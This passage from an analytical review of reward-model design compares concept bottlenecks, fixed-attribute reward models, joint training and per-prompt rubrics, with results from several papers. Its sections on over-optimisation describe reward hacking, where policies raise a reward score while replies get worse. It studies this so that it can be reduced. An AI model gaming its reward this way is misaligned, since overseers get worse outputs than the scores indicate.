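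Their main result narrows the gap further when only ten of the 1,000 features matter, even if nobody knows which ten. With k relevant features out of d, and n comparisons, the best guaranteed error is proportional to k log(d/k)/n, or about 46/n here. An undivided model that reached this rate would overtake the ten-part list at about 720 comparisons, but reaching it exactly would require an infeasible search through every possible set of ten features. A practical method that penalises large weights achieves a rate of k log(d)/n under further assumptions about the data, and would match the list at about 1,180 comparisons. The relevant features must already exist among the model's unnamed numbers.

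These figures show the direction of each effect, but a developer can't use them to predict where a real project would break even. If both designs have the same constant c, every break-even point rises to c times as many comparisons. In one of the upper bounds that Yao and colleagues prove, the constant exceeds 1,000 under their standard settings, though such bounds are usually loose. The quality of the list matters just as much, since cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the first break-even point from 19,800 comparisons to 198,000.

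Omissions can also produce confident mistakes. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) simulated a walker who had not noticed some shortcuts in a maze. A learner that ignored this possibility confidently mistook which goal the walker preferred.

### What the parts cost to score

The illustration assumes the ten part scores are already available and correct, but usually somebody has to train a model to produce them. The standard design for this is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Such a model first predicts named concepts from the input, then predicts the final label from those predictions alone. In their knee X-ray task, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis.

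Koh and colleagues worked out when this should beat direct prediction in a simple linear setting where the concepts are complete. Let σ_C² be the variance of the noise in the concept labels and σ_Y² the variance of the further noise in the final label. As the number of examples grows, the bottleneck's excess error divided by the direct model's is at most

( (k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C² ) / ( σ_Y² + σ_C² )

With ten concepts and 1,000 input dimensions, the ratio is about 0.10 if the concept noise is a tenth of the label noise, about 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.9 if the concepts are nine times noisier than the label. The ratio rises because the bottleneck still has to learn how each concept depends on all 1,000 dimensions, which is harder with noisy concept labels. If the same ratio held for comparisons, equal noise would move the break-even point in the illustration from 19,800 to 9,900.

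This result favours base properties, because labellers agree about them more readily than about evaluative sub-concepts. If labels for respect are nearly as noisy as labels for kindness, most of the statistical gain disappears. But a list of base properties is likely to leave out more of what people mean by kindness, so choosing between the two kinds of parts probably means trading label noise against omission. The formula also understates how much labelling the bottleneck needs, because it counts examples rather than labels, and each bottleneck example needs ten extra labels.

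*Concept Bottleneck Models* reports mixed results. On 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, two of the three bottleneck versions predicted severity slightly better than a standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. One of them matched the standard network using about a quarter of the data. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the standard network misclassified 17.5% of birds, while bottlenecks that learned the attributes separately misclassified about 24%. Training both stages together reduced this to 19.9%, and a network that predicted the attributes only as a side task did best, at 16.2%.

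One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists use those ten concepts when they assign the arthritis grade, so the list was nearly complete, whereas there is no agreed list of signs for grading kindness.

Koh and colleagues did find an advantage for bottlenecks on birds when they pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottlenecks. They caution that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily help in this way.

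### Hidden information in the part scores

A concept list is complete if the input reveals nothing more about the label once someone knows the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that complete lists are rare in practice and shows how much a short list can reduce accuracy. With 22 concepts for the birds, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% correctly. A hybrid that added 500 unnamed features to the same 22 concepts identified 73.3%.

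Information that the list omits can also reach the final score without any extra features, which researchers call leakage. Suppose one reply gets 0.71 for warmth and another gets 0.74. Both count as warm, but the model may have learned to use the small gap to record that the second reply respects the applicant's decisions. The final stage can then use this information even though respect is not on the list. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to graded scores like these and describes a case in which concepts that carried no information about the label still led to accurate predictions of it.

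Leakage makes up for omissions, but the part scores then no longer mean what their names suggest. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes testing for leakage by predicting the label once from the true concept values and once from the model's concept scores. If the model's scores predict the label better, they contain extra information. Checking how accurately the model predicts each concept won't reveal this. Developers can block much of the leakage by rounding each score to yes or no before the final stage, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses, but then the model loses the omitted information again.

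Low leakage does not show that a model relies on its concepts either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, and one scored almost zero because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label directly from the image.

Espinosa Zarlenga defends a "benign" form of leakage, though most researchers in this field treat leakage as a defect. In the benign form, the extra information stays separate from the named concepts, and a person can still improve the prediction by correcting a concept score. To encourage this, training sets the concepts to their true values and penalises any remaining errors. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid and in the strict bottleneck. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts. Without the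 penalty, the overlap was 2.01.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts in a familiar way, but it does not show how much the 500 unnamed features contribute together. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. That seems too strong, because a strict bottleneck's predictions depend only on its concept scores, although many of those predictions are wrong.

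Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model this way. It scores each response on ten concepts and adds the scores using weights that depend on the prompt:

r(x, y) = w₁(x)·c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)·c₁₀(x, y)

The ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Verbosity is close to a base property, and complexity arguably is too, but most of the others are evaluations. The response pairs came from UltraFeedback, a large collection of responses from 17 language models. GPT-4o labeled each pair by choosing which response did better on each concept.

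The main experiments compared ways of choosing which concept labels to collect. Choosing the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most improved its concept accuracy faster than choosing at random. But this did not improve preference accuracy, which was about the same for every method. Leakage could explain this, since the model uses graded scores and trains both stages together. The experiments do not establish whether the bottleneck outperforms an undivided reward model. Laguna and colleagues also report that concept labels brought no improvement when the underlying language model had probably seen UltraFeedback in pretraining. They treat this as a contamination problem, but the result also fits the illustration if the model had already learned most of what the labels would teach.

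### When a complete list still fails

A list can contain everything relevant and still give wrong verdicts if the aggregation rule is a weighted sum. In an invented example, a chatbot comments on a draft. Its reply is either frank about the faults or gentle, and the writer either wants criticism or doesn't. Suppose those two facts settle whether the reply is kind:

| | Writer wants criticism | Writer doesn't want criticism |
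|---|---|---|
| **Frank** | Kind | Unkind |
| **Gentle** | Unkind | Kind |

An additive score S gives some number of points for the tone and some number for the writer's wish, and classes a reply as kind if the total exceeds a threshold t. No choice of points gets all four cases right. In the two kind cases taken together, each tone and each wish appears exactly once, and the same is true of the two unkind cases. So whatever the points are,

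S(frank, wants) + S(gentle, doesn't) = S(frank, doesn't) + S(gentle, wants)

If all four verdicts were right, both totals on the left would exceed t and neither total on the right would, so the left side would be greater than 2t and the right side at most 2t. That is impossible because the two sides are equal. Three correct verdicts are possible. For example, a developer could give one point for frankness and one point if the writer wants criticism, and set the threshold at 1.5. That score misclassifies only the gentle reply to a writer who doesn't want criticism.

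An interaction term, which multiplies two parts together, repairs the score. Let F be 1 for a frank reply and 0 for a gentle one, and let W be 1 if the writer wants criticism and 0 otherwise. Then

S = 1 − F − W + 2FW

equals 1 in both kind cases and 0 in both unkind ones.

An additive score does even worse on comparisons, because both replies answer the same writer. The points for W cancel, so either the frank reply scores higher for every writer or the gentle one does. Prompt-dependent weights like those of Laguna and colleagues avoid this, because the weight on frankness can be positive for one writer and negative for another. Multiplying a reply's score by such a weight is itself an interaction.

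Whether the interaction term is still a base property depends on how the developer defines it. If F means "names at least one fault" and W means "the prompt asks for criticism", both are checkable, and so is their product. But someone who asks for honest feedback on a eulogy an hour before the funeral may not want any, and the grant applicant never said what she wanted. To handle such cases, the developer has to replace W with a judgement about the person, so the term becomes something like "fits what the person needs". This is an evaluative sub-concept because it requires a view about what is good for that person, which is the evaluation that Elstein and Hurka's three-part analysis leaves inside the description.

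Interactions also add weights to estimate. Ten yes-or-no parts have 45 pairs, so including every pair raises the number of weights from ten to 55, still far below 1,000. Including every combination of parts raises it to 1,023, and the list then has no statistical advantage over the undivided model in the illustration.

### Weighted sums and isotonic rules

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how misleading it can be to assume that people who score several criteria combine those scores linearly into an overall score. They assume only that the true rule is isotonic, meaning that raising one criterion's score while the others stay the same never lowers the overall score. Weighted sums with no negative weights are isotonic, but so is a rule that takes the lowest score.

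Their first result is that some isotonic rules can't be closely approximated by weighted sums, or even by a much broader family of formulas that can rescale each criterion, multiply criteria together and transform the total. However much data the developer has, the best formula in the family still has an error of at least some fixed constant on these rules, which is as bad as random guessing up to a constant factor. A weighted sum fails because the way it ranks one pair determines how it ranks many others. If it scores (1, 2) above (2, 1), it must also score (2, 3) above (3, 2), whereas real evaluators might care more about the second criterion only at low levels. The result requires at least four possible values for each criterion, so it is consistent with the repair in the frank-or-gentle case.

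Kitch and Shah also prove that formulas with rescaling but no interactions can put a constant fraction of pairs in the wrong order. Another result is that uneven data can give two criteria unequal weights in a linear fit, even when the true rule treats them identically. So although a weighted sum is easier to inspect than a network, its weights may not reflect what people care about.

These are worst cases, and Kitch and Shah designed their alternative to lose little accuracy when the linear assumption is true. It fits an isotonic rule with a penalty for differing from the nearest weighted sum, and chooses the size of the penalty by testing on held-out data. If the true rule is linear, the method's guaranteed error is within a constant factor of linear regression's. If the true rule is any other isotonic rule, the error still falls towards zero as data is added, but the guaranteed error falls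 very slowly when there are many criteria. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as much data with two criteria and about 1,000 times as much with ten.

In simulations with two criteria, where the overall score followed the lower of the two weighted scores, linear regression's error was about 1.2 times the new method's with 50 examples and over 13 times with 1,000. The gain was smaller on 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel ratings with six criteria, such as cleanliness and service. The method reduced error in predicting overall ratings by only 11.6%, because most of the remaining error came from disagreement and noise among travellers. It reduced the avoidable part of the error by an estimated 69%.

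The overall ratings in 75,859 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, departed more clearly from a weighted sum. A one-point increase in soundness, presentation or contribution added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other two scores were low, and about 1.2 when they were high. In the held-out test, predictions were most accurate with no penalty and least accurate with the purely linear rule.

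However, an isotonic rule cannot represent the frank-or-gentle case, because it cannot lower the kindness score when a reply moves from gentle to frank, even if the writer doesn't want criticism. The isotonic assumption suits evaluative sub-concepts such as soundness or respect, where more is rarely worse, but not base properties such as an apology, a joke or a blunt remark, which may help in one reply and hurt in another. A developer who chooses base properties will therefore need interactions. Evaluative sub-concepts often don't require them, because whoever scores "respectful" has already taken the context into account.

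### Can the parts be traded against each other?

Another objection is that no such aggregation rule is legitimate, because a weighted sum treats a fixed amount of one value as worth a fixed amount of another. If warmth has a weight of 2 and respect a weight of 1, losing one point of warmth is always as bad as losing two points of respect. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* applies this objection to reward models, using helpfulness and harmfulness as examples.

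The post relies on a distinction from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both, but people may still be able to compare options that involve them with respect to some "covering consideration". If that consideration is benefit to humanity, for example, refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better than explaining it, even if no amount of helpfulness equals one unit of harm. The post argues that developers should not train separate reward models for helpfulness and harm and combine the results, because such systems would probably go wrong in new situations whose trade-offs the designers did not foresee. It recommends asking people which whole response is better under the covering consideration, which amounts to undivided scoring.

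One commenter doubted that any major developer combines separate scores without regard to context, and pointed out that nobody has labels for "beneficial for humanity". A developer can also reply that only a plain weighted sum fixes how much a gain on one score offsets a loss on another. Prompt-dependent weights and isotonic rules let that amount vary with the situation.

Undivided scoring has the same problem. A Bradley-Terry reward puts every response on one numerical scale, so it also implies that some gain in warmth would make up for a given loss of respect, though the rate is harder to see. Yao and colleagues note that representing preferences by a single number presupposes that they are complete and transitive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny completeness by allowing people to leave two options unranked, a deeper objection that applies to both designs.

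Chang's own distinction also offers a solution for thick concepts, because kindness can serve as the covering consideration. A weight on warmth then has to represent only how much warmth contributes to a reply's kindness, not how much warmth is worth compared with respect in general. This works only if the contributions are stable enough to estimate, and people may not agree on them. Kitch and Shah found that reviewers with the same criterion scores often gave different overall ratings. In a simplified model of the conference's decisions, they estimate that nearly 16% would change if every reviewer combined the criteria as the community does on average. A developer who fits one set of weights to many labellers likewise replaces each labeller's way of combining the criteria with an average.

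## Do reward models built from a fixed list of attributes predict preferences better?

According to the statistical argument for splitting a concept, a short list of parts should help most when preference comparisons are scarce and the list leaves out little. Several teams have built reward models that score every response on one fixed list of attributes, though they aimed to capture general helpfulness rather than kindness. Some of these models beat an undivided one. But the models being compared often also differ in base model, training data or number of labels, so it takes some work to tell how much of the gain comes from splitting.

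### Compositional preference models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, replaced the learned overall score with a short list and a simple formula. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer chooses the features. Go and colleagues chose 13: helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the asker's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, enough detail, bias, repetition, excessive length, and whether the response considers the asker's context and preferences. They added the response's length in tokens as a fourteenth.
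2. A language model scores the response from 1 to 10 on each feature, with a separate prompt for each.
3. The developer rescales each feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then subtracts one response's scores from the other's.
4. A logistic regression learns from these differences which response people preferred.

The result is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = λ₁·f₁(x, y) + … + λ₁₄·f₁₄(x, y)

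Training sets only the 14 weights and leaves the language model as it was.

For a controlled comparison, Go and colleagues used the same 3-billion-parameter model, Flan-T5-XL, to score the features in one design and fine-tuned it as an ordinary reward model in the other. They sampled 20,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, in which people compared replies from an AI assistant, and SHP, which has human-written replies to online posts. Each reward model then picked the best of 16 new replies, and Claude 2 compared that pick with a random reply from the same 16.

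| Reward model | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| 14 features, scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Undivided, fine-tuned from Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Undivided, from other developers with more data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

When both designs used Flan-T5, the list won by about 15 points on HH-RLHF. On SHP the gap was 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. The test is also biased towards the list, because Go and colleagues told Claude to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which are all on the list. In the last row, an undivided model with enough data did at least as well as the Flan-T5 list. This fits the break-even argument, although the undivided model also had a different base model.

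A second experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of splitting the judgement into features. With only the helpfulness score, the prompted Flan-T5 reached 70.7% on HH-RLHF. Adding the other 13 features raised that to 74.2%, and a list of six reached 75.4%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points. So about three quarters of the 15-point advantage came from prompting the language model instead of fine-tuning it, and the rest could be noise. Go and colleagues suggest that they had too little data to fine-tune a robust undivided model, while a prompted model can rely on its pretraining. Helpfulness is also one of the 14 features, so the full model combines an overall judgement with 13 adjustments.

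### Over-optimisation and the meaning of the weights

The list did much better in a test of over-optimisation, the form of reward hacking in which selecting for higher scores stops producing better replies. Go and colleagues treated the undivided models in the last row of the table as the truth, used them to relabel the training pairs, and trained each design on the new labels. Each trained model then picked the reply it scored highest from up to 256 candidates. If a model has learned the right thing, the true score of its picks should rise with its own score as the number of candidates grows.

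For the Flan-T5 list, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.93 on both datasets. For the undivided model it was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on SHP, so on SHP its rising scores were almost unrelated to quality. The correlation for the GPT-3.5 list was close to 1, but that list was used to choose from at most 16 replies, which left less opportunity for error. These correlations are better evidence for the list than the win rates are. However, Go and colleagues report no such test for the single helpfulness score, so the robustness might come from leaving the language model unchanged rather than from splitting helpfulness into attributes.

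They also trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data. Two models built from the attribute list agreed closely once each had seen more than 500 examples, whereas two undivided models often diverged. This fits the estimation argument, since the first design has 14 weights to learn and the second has billions. But two models can agree and both be wrong, and the paper doesn't report how often either design predicts a human choice correctly.

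The weights are hard to interpret, partly because they change with the model that scores the features. Suppose the brisk reply to the grant applicant scores one standard deviation higher for enough detail, the quiet reply scores one standard deviation higher for considering her context, and they tie on everything else. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the weights are 0.235 for detail and 0.043 for context, which give the brisk reply a 55% chance of winning. With Flan-T5, they are 0.244 and 0.420, which give the quiet reply a 54% chance. The weight for readability changes sign, from 0.184 with GPT-3.5 to −0.120 with Flan-T5. Each set of weights compensates for its own scorer's biases and for overlap between the features, so neither directly measures what people value.

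### Letting a program find the features

A developer who lists attributes by hand may miss some. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of features in *Dataset Featurization*. GPT-4o compares each response with five others and proposes five features that set it apart. The program groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and drops those that fewer than 5% of the responses have. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then tries to predict the text of each response from a list of its features. The program adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that makes the text easiest to predict.

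Bravansky and colleagues ran this on 1,000 preferred responses from each of the datasets that Go and colleagues used. The method selects features without considering how well they predict preferences. It uses preferences only at the end, when GPT-4 scores each feature from 1 to 10 and a linear model learns the weights.

| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
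|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 that Go and colleagues chose | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
| Top 5 found automatically | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
| Top 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| Top 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

On SHP, the program matched the experts' 14 features with 14 of its own and beat them with 50. On HH-RLHF, it needed 50 features to come within a point of the experts' 14. Longer lists predicted human choices better, as expected if short lists omit things, but using them to choose replies did not produce better ones. Going from 14 to 50 features on SHP raised accuracy by about 2 points and lowered the win rate by more than 13. The comparison did not include a model that gives one overall score, so it does not show whether either kind of list does better than such a model.

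The learned weights are quite different for the two datasets. On HH-RLHF, the largest are for "includes educational content" (0.283), "implies a misunderstanding" (−0.215) and clear, distinct sections (0.206). On SHP, the largest is for conveying surprise (0.217), and a playful tone has a weight of 0.159. Another SHP feature, offering a broader perspective on job treatment (0.111), is plainly specific to one kind of post, so a developer could not reuse it for a general assistant.

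Most of these features are base properties or close to them, while most of the experts' features are evaluations. The near-tie on HH-RLHF therefore suggests that descriptive features can predict much of what an evaluative list can predict about those choices. This is only weak evidence against Shapelessness, though, because GPT-4 scored every feature and Bravansky and colleagues measured accuracy on the same dataset that supplied the features. The 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, also leaves a lot for other properties to explain.

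### Attribute ratings from people

In both of those systems a language model supplies the part scores, while in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets people do. *HelpSteer* (2023) has about 37,000 items, which contractors rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each prompt has four responses, so rating them takes four judgements per attribute, whereas comparing every pair would take six. With ten responses, rating would take ten judgements and comparing every pair would take 45.

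*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes and made the labelling much stricter. At least three annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on every attribute, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which helped them score consistently. About 1,000 people took part. The researchers and their contractor discarded roughly half of the annotations, which left 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

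The lists mix the two kinds of part, and two of the three include the whole concept as one of its own parts:

| List | Base properties, or close to them | Evaluative sub-concepts | The whole, listed as a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go and colleagues** | Length in tokens, repetition, factuality | Specific enough, enough detail, too long, easy to understand, readable, relevant, unbiased, grasps the intent, considers context, considers preferences | Helpfulness |
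| **Bravansky and colleagues** (from the largest weights) | Clear sections, first-person perspective, references to external resources, surprise | Polite acknowledgement, playful tone | None |
| **HelpSteer and HelpSteer2** | Verbosity, complexity, correctness | Coherence | Helpfulness |

Factuality and correctness are the hardest to classify. Two people who disagree about whether a reply is helpful could still agree that a claim in it is true, so these attributes pass the rough test for a base property. But a rater who scores a whole reply for correctness has to decide which errors matter, and in HelpSteer2 the correctness ratings rise and fall almost exactly with the helpfulness ratings. Neither fixed list includes warmth or respect. If the quiet reply to the grant applicant is kinder, its kindness could raise its HelpSteer2 score only through helpfulness, the only attribute that nobody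 has split into simpler ones.

Base properties should have an advantage here, because cleaner labels help a model that learns through its parts. The annotators' agreement points the other way. Wang and colleagues measured it with a statistic that equals 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly:

| Attribute | First annotations | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|
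| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 |

People agreed more about helpfulness than about verbosity. Part of the final gap comes from the filtering, which removed responses whose helpfulness scores were far apart but did not do the same for verbosity scores. The agreement statistic also tends to be lower when most responses get similar scores, and verbosity scores varied much less than helpfulness scores. But people already agreed more about helpfulness in the first annotations, probably because scoring verbosity requires a judgement on a vague scale. Two people can agree that a response has 300 words and still disagree about whether to score it 2 or 3. Developers lose much of the advantage of using a measurable property when they ask people to rate it instead of measuring it.

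### One model with several outputs

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on these ratings by giving a language model five output heads, one for each attribute. Training minimises the squared gap between each output and the annotators' rating. To get one number from the five, they used

0.65·helpfulness + 0.8·correctness + 0.45·coherence

which leaves out verbosity and complexity altogether. They settled on these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected responses on the prompts of RewardBench, a public benchmark on which they also report their main results, so RewardBench is a soft test of this rule. The benchmark has 2,985 items in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A model's score is its preference accuracy, averaged over the categories.

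On RewardBench, Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1 after training on the original HelpSteer. The base model and the five attributes were the same, so the difference of nearly 23 points comes from the data. Switching the base model to Nemotron-4 340B while keeping the HelpSteer2 data added 3.2 points.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the five ratings themselves help, because a model that has to predict verbosity separately is less likely to mistake length for quality, and because ratings on a 0-to-4 scale can be compared across prompts, whereas Bradley-Terry rewards cannot. The second advantage comes from collecting ratings, not from splitting quality into attributes, since a model that predicted only helpfulness ratings would have it too. The first is plausible, but testing it would require an undivided model trained on the same annotations, which their comparison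 doesn't include. HelpSteer2 has about a tenth as many response pairs as older collections such as HH-RLHF, but the difference in labelling work is smaller, because each annotator gives ten scores per pair instead of making one choice.

ArmoRM, another reward model from 2024, has one head per attribute and a small "gating" network that sets each attribute's weight based on the prompt. Its reward has the same form as in Laguna and colleagues' concept bottleneck. The gate could reward verbosity when someone wants a full history of Peru and penalise it when they want the name of its capital. But the gate needs its own training data, about a million examples in addition to the 585,400 used to train the heads.

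### Training an overall score and attributes together

The attribute ratings can also help to train a single overall score. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that comparisons are plentiful but contain little information about why one response won, and that good attribute ratings, which are more informative, are scarce. Training a separate model on each and averaging their scores doubles the computation, and the weaker attribute model can make the average less accurate.

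Their solution is a single network with two sets of heads. As in an ordinary reward model, an overall head computes r_s = w·φ(x, y) from the numbers φ that represent the prompt and response. Each of K attribute heads computes a score from the same numbers with weights of its own. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

- the Bradley-Terry loss of the overall head on a set of comparisons
- the squared error of the attribute heads on a set of rated responses.

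The two sets can contain different prompts and responses. Both losses adjust the shared network, so training on the ratings also changes the inputs to the overall head. After training, a developer can use the overall head's score, the average of the attribute heads' scores, or the average of those two values.

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about how the outputs relate. If r_m is the average of the attribute scores, then for every prompt and response

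r_m(x, y) ≥ c·r_s(x, y) − ε

for constants c and ε, so a high overall score guarantees some minimum for the average attribute score. The theorem assumes that both sets of heads have reached the best possible weights for unlimited data, and it has three further conditions:

1. The numbers in φ are bounded.
2. The training responses vary in every direction that φ can represent. Formally, the second-moment matrices Σ_S, for differences between preferred and rejected responses, and Σ_M, for rated responses, are positive definite.
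3. The entries of α = μᵀ Σ_M⁻¹ C have a non-negative sum. Here μ is the average difference in φ between preferred and rejected responses, and C is the average product of φ and the attribute ratings.

The third condition requires the entries of α to add up to zero or more. The best attribute weights are Σ_M⁻¹C, so each entry of α is the average amount by which one attribute head scores preferred responses above rejected ones. The constant c is the sum of these entries divided by K·μᵀΣ_S⁻¹μ. If the sum is zero, c is zero and the overall score guarantees nothing, and the proof relies on a positive sum.

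Even with a positive sum, the guarantee is loose. If c = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, a reply with an overall score of 2 must average at least 0.8 on the attributes, and a reply with a score of 1 must average at least 0.3. The second reply could still have the higher average, for example 1.5 against 0.8. A reply can also have a good average but score terribly on one attribute. And ε grows with whatever the attribute heads measure that the overall head doesn't, so the bound is weakest when the attributes add the most information.

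According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the squared error of both sets of heads. The theorem relies on Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Ratings add to the information that comparisons provide about the shared network, so the estimates vary less between samples. The result holds only if a single setting of the network is right for both tasks and there is enough data for large-sample approximations to hold. The same reasoning would apply to almost any related labels, whether or not they describe parts of the concept.

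### Results of joint training

Zhang and colleagues trained all the designs on two base models and two sizes of dataset. The larger setting has 400,000 comparisons and 240,000 responses with attribute ratings from a GPT model. The smaller has 40,000 comparisons and the 20,000 or so human-rated responses in HelpSteer2. These are the RewardBench scores, where guessing would earn about 50:

| Base model and data | Overall score alone | Attributes alone | Joint: overall head | Joint: attribute heads |
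|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, larger | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |

The first two columns are the closest this literature comes to a direct comparison of preference accuracy, and the attribute model ties once and loses three times. However, it has fewer labelled responses, and a plain average is a poor way to combine HelpSteer2's attributes because it weights verbosity as heavily as correctness.

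Joint training beat both separate designs in every row, except that the Gemma model's attribute heads still trailed an undivided model in the larger setting. But the joint model learns from both datasets, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. Zhang and colleagues partly control for this with a smaller experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, in which they turned the attribute ratings into comparisons so that both losses used the same responses. Joint training still improved the overall head from 52.9 to 56.4 on one dataset, and the attribute heads from 51.3 to 56.8 on another. These scores are so close to guessing that they provide little evidence about strong reward models.

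The advantage also held on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 training comparisons from a collection called Unified-Feedback, the overall head of the joint model predicted preferences more accurately than an undivided Gemma model on held-out pairs from that collection (76.0% against 72.1%) and on two separate test sets, HHH-Alignment (83.2% against 73.4%) and MT-Bench (73.4% against 71.2%). A group of three undivided models scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, at 73.7%. With a tenth of the comparisons, joint training gained 4 to 7 points on all three test sets.

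Zhang and colleagues trained policies with the reward models and scored the replies using a larger undivided model as a stand-in for people. On familiar prompts, training against an undivided Gemma reward model improved the replies and then made them worse, even as the reward kept rising. Replies kept improving under the joint model. The joint model's lead was wider on unfamiliar prompts, but with the stronger Mistral base, the undivided model showed no clear reward hacking either. Averaging two separately trained Gemma models did worse than the undivided model alone at picking the best of many replies, which supports the worry about a weak attribute model.

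With the joint design, developers can use attributes in training and still give the policy a single reward from the overall head. That reward is as opaque as any other single score. The attribute heads can still score each response, but the theorem guarantees only a loose relationship between their average and the reward.

### Which designs have led RewardBench

Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to train a 340-billion-parameter model that scores fixed attributes. In June 2024 it ranked first on RewardBench, with a score of 92.0. Among the models they list, ArmoRM came second at 90.8, ahead of a proprietary Cohere model at 89.5. These results are more than two years old and the base models are several generations behind, so they don't show which design leads now.

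Even at the time, the results for splitting were mixed. The leading model scored 67.4 on an optional part of the benchmark that draws on older preference datasets, while Cohere's scored 78.2. Wang and colleagues think the other models did better because they were trained on data from the same sources, which would make this another case of data mattering more than design.

Zhang and colleagues later compared their joint models with these systems. They replaced the plain average of the attribute heads with a gate like ArmoRM's and trained the gate on the same comparisons as the overall head.

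| Model | Parameters | Attribute-rated examples | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | 20,000 | 92.0 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 585,400 | 90.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 20,000 | 90.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Mistral | 7 billion | 20,000 | 89.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 | 70 billion | 20,000 | 88.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores slightly higher than one ten times its size, though it also had 40,000 comparisons that the larger model lacked. A model with the same base and training data scored only 79.9 using a plain average of its attribute scores. The gate therefore seems to add about 9 points, far more than adding attributes to the list did in the experiments of Go and colleagues or Bravansky and colleagues. The gate's weights are learned from people's overall choices between whole responses.

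## Do criteria written for each prompt train better models than one overall score?

A gate can change how much each attribute counts for each prompt, but it can't add an attribute that the list lacks, such as whether the answer mentions the grant applicant's eight months. A rubric written for each prompt can include such an attribute, and some developers train the policy on how well its answers meet that rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, calls a rubric "analytic" if a judge scores each dimension by degree and "atomic" if each criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. HelpSteer2's five ratings are analytic, while most rubrics written for a single prompt are atomic.

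### From a prompt to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared several ways of turning such criteria into a reward. Their basic method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, where a pitfall is a common mistake.
2. The policy writes 16 answers to the prompt.
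3. A judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward.
4. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average of the 16 and makes above-average answers more probable.

The formula in step 3 is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = ( w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ ) / ( w₁ + … + wₖ )

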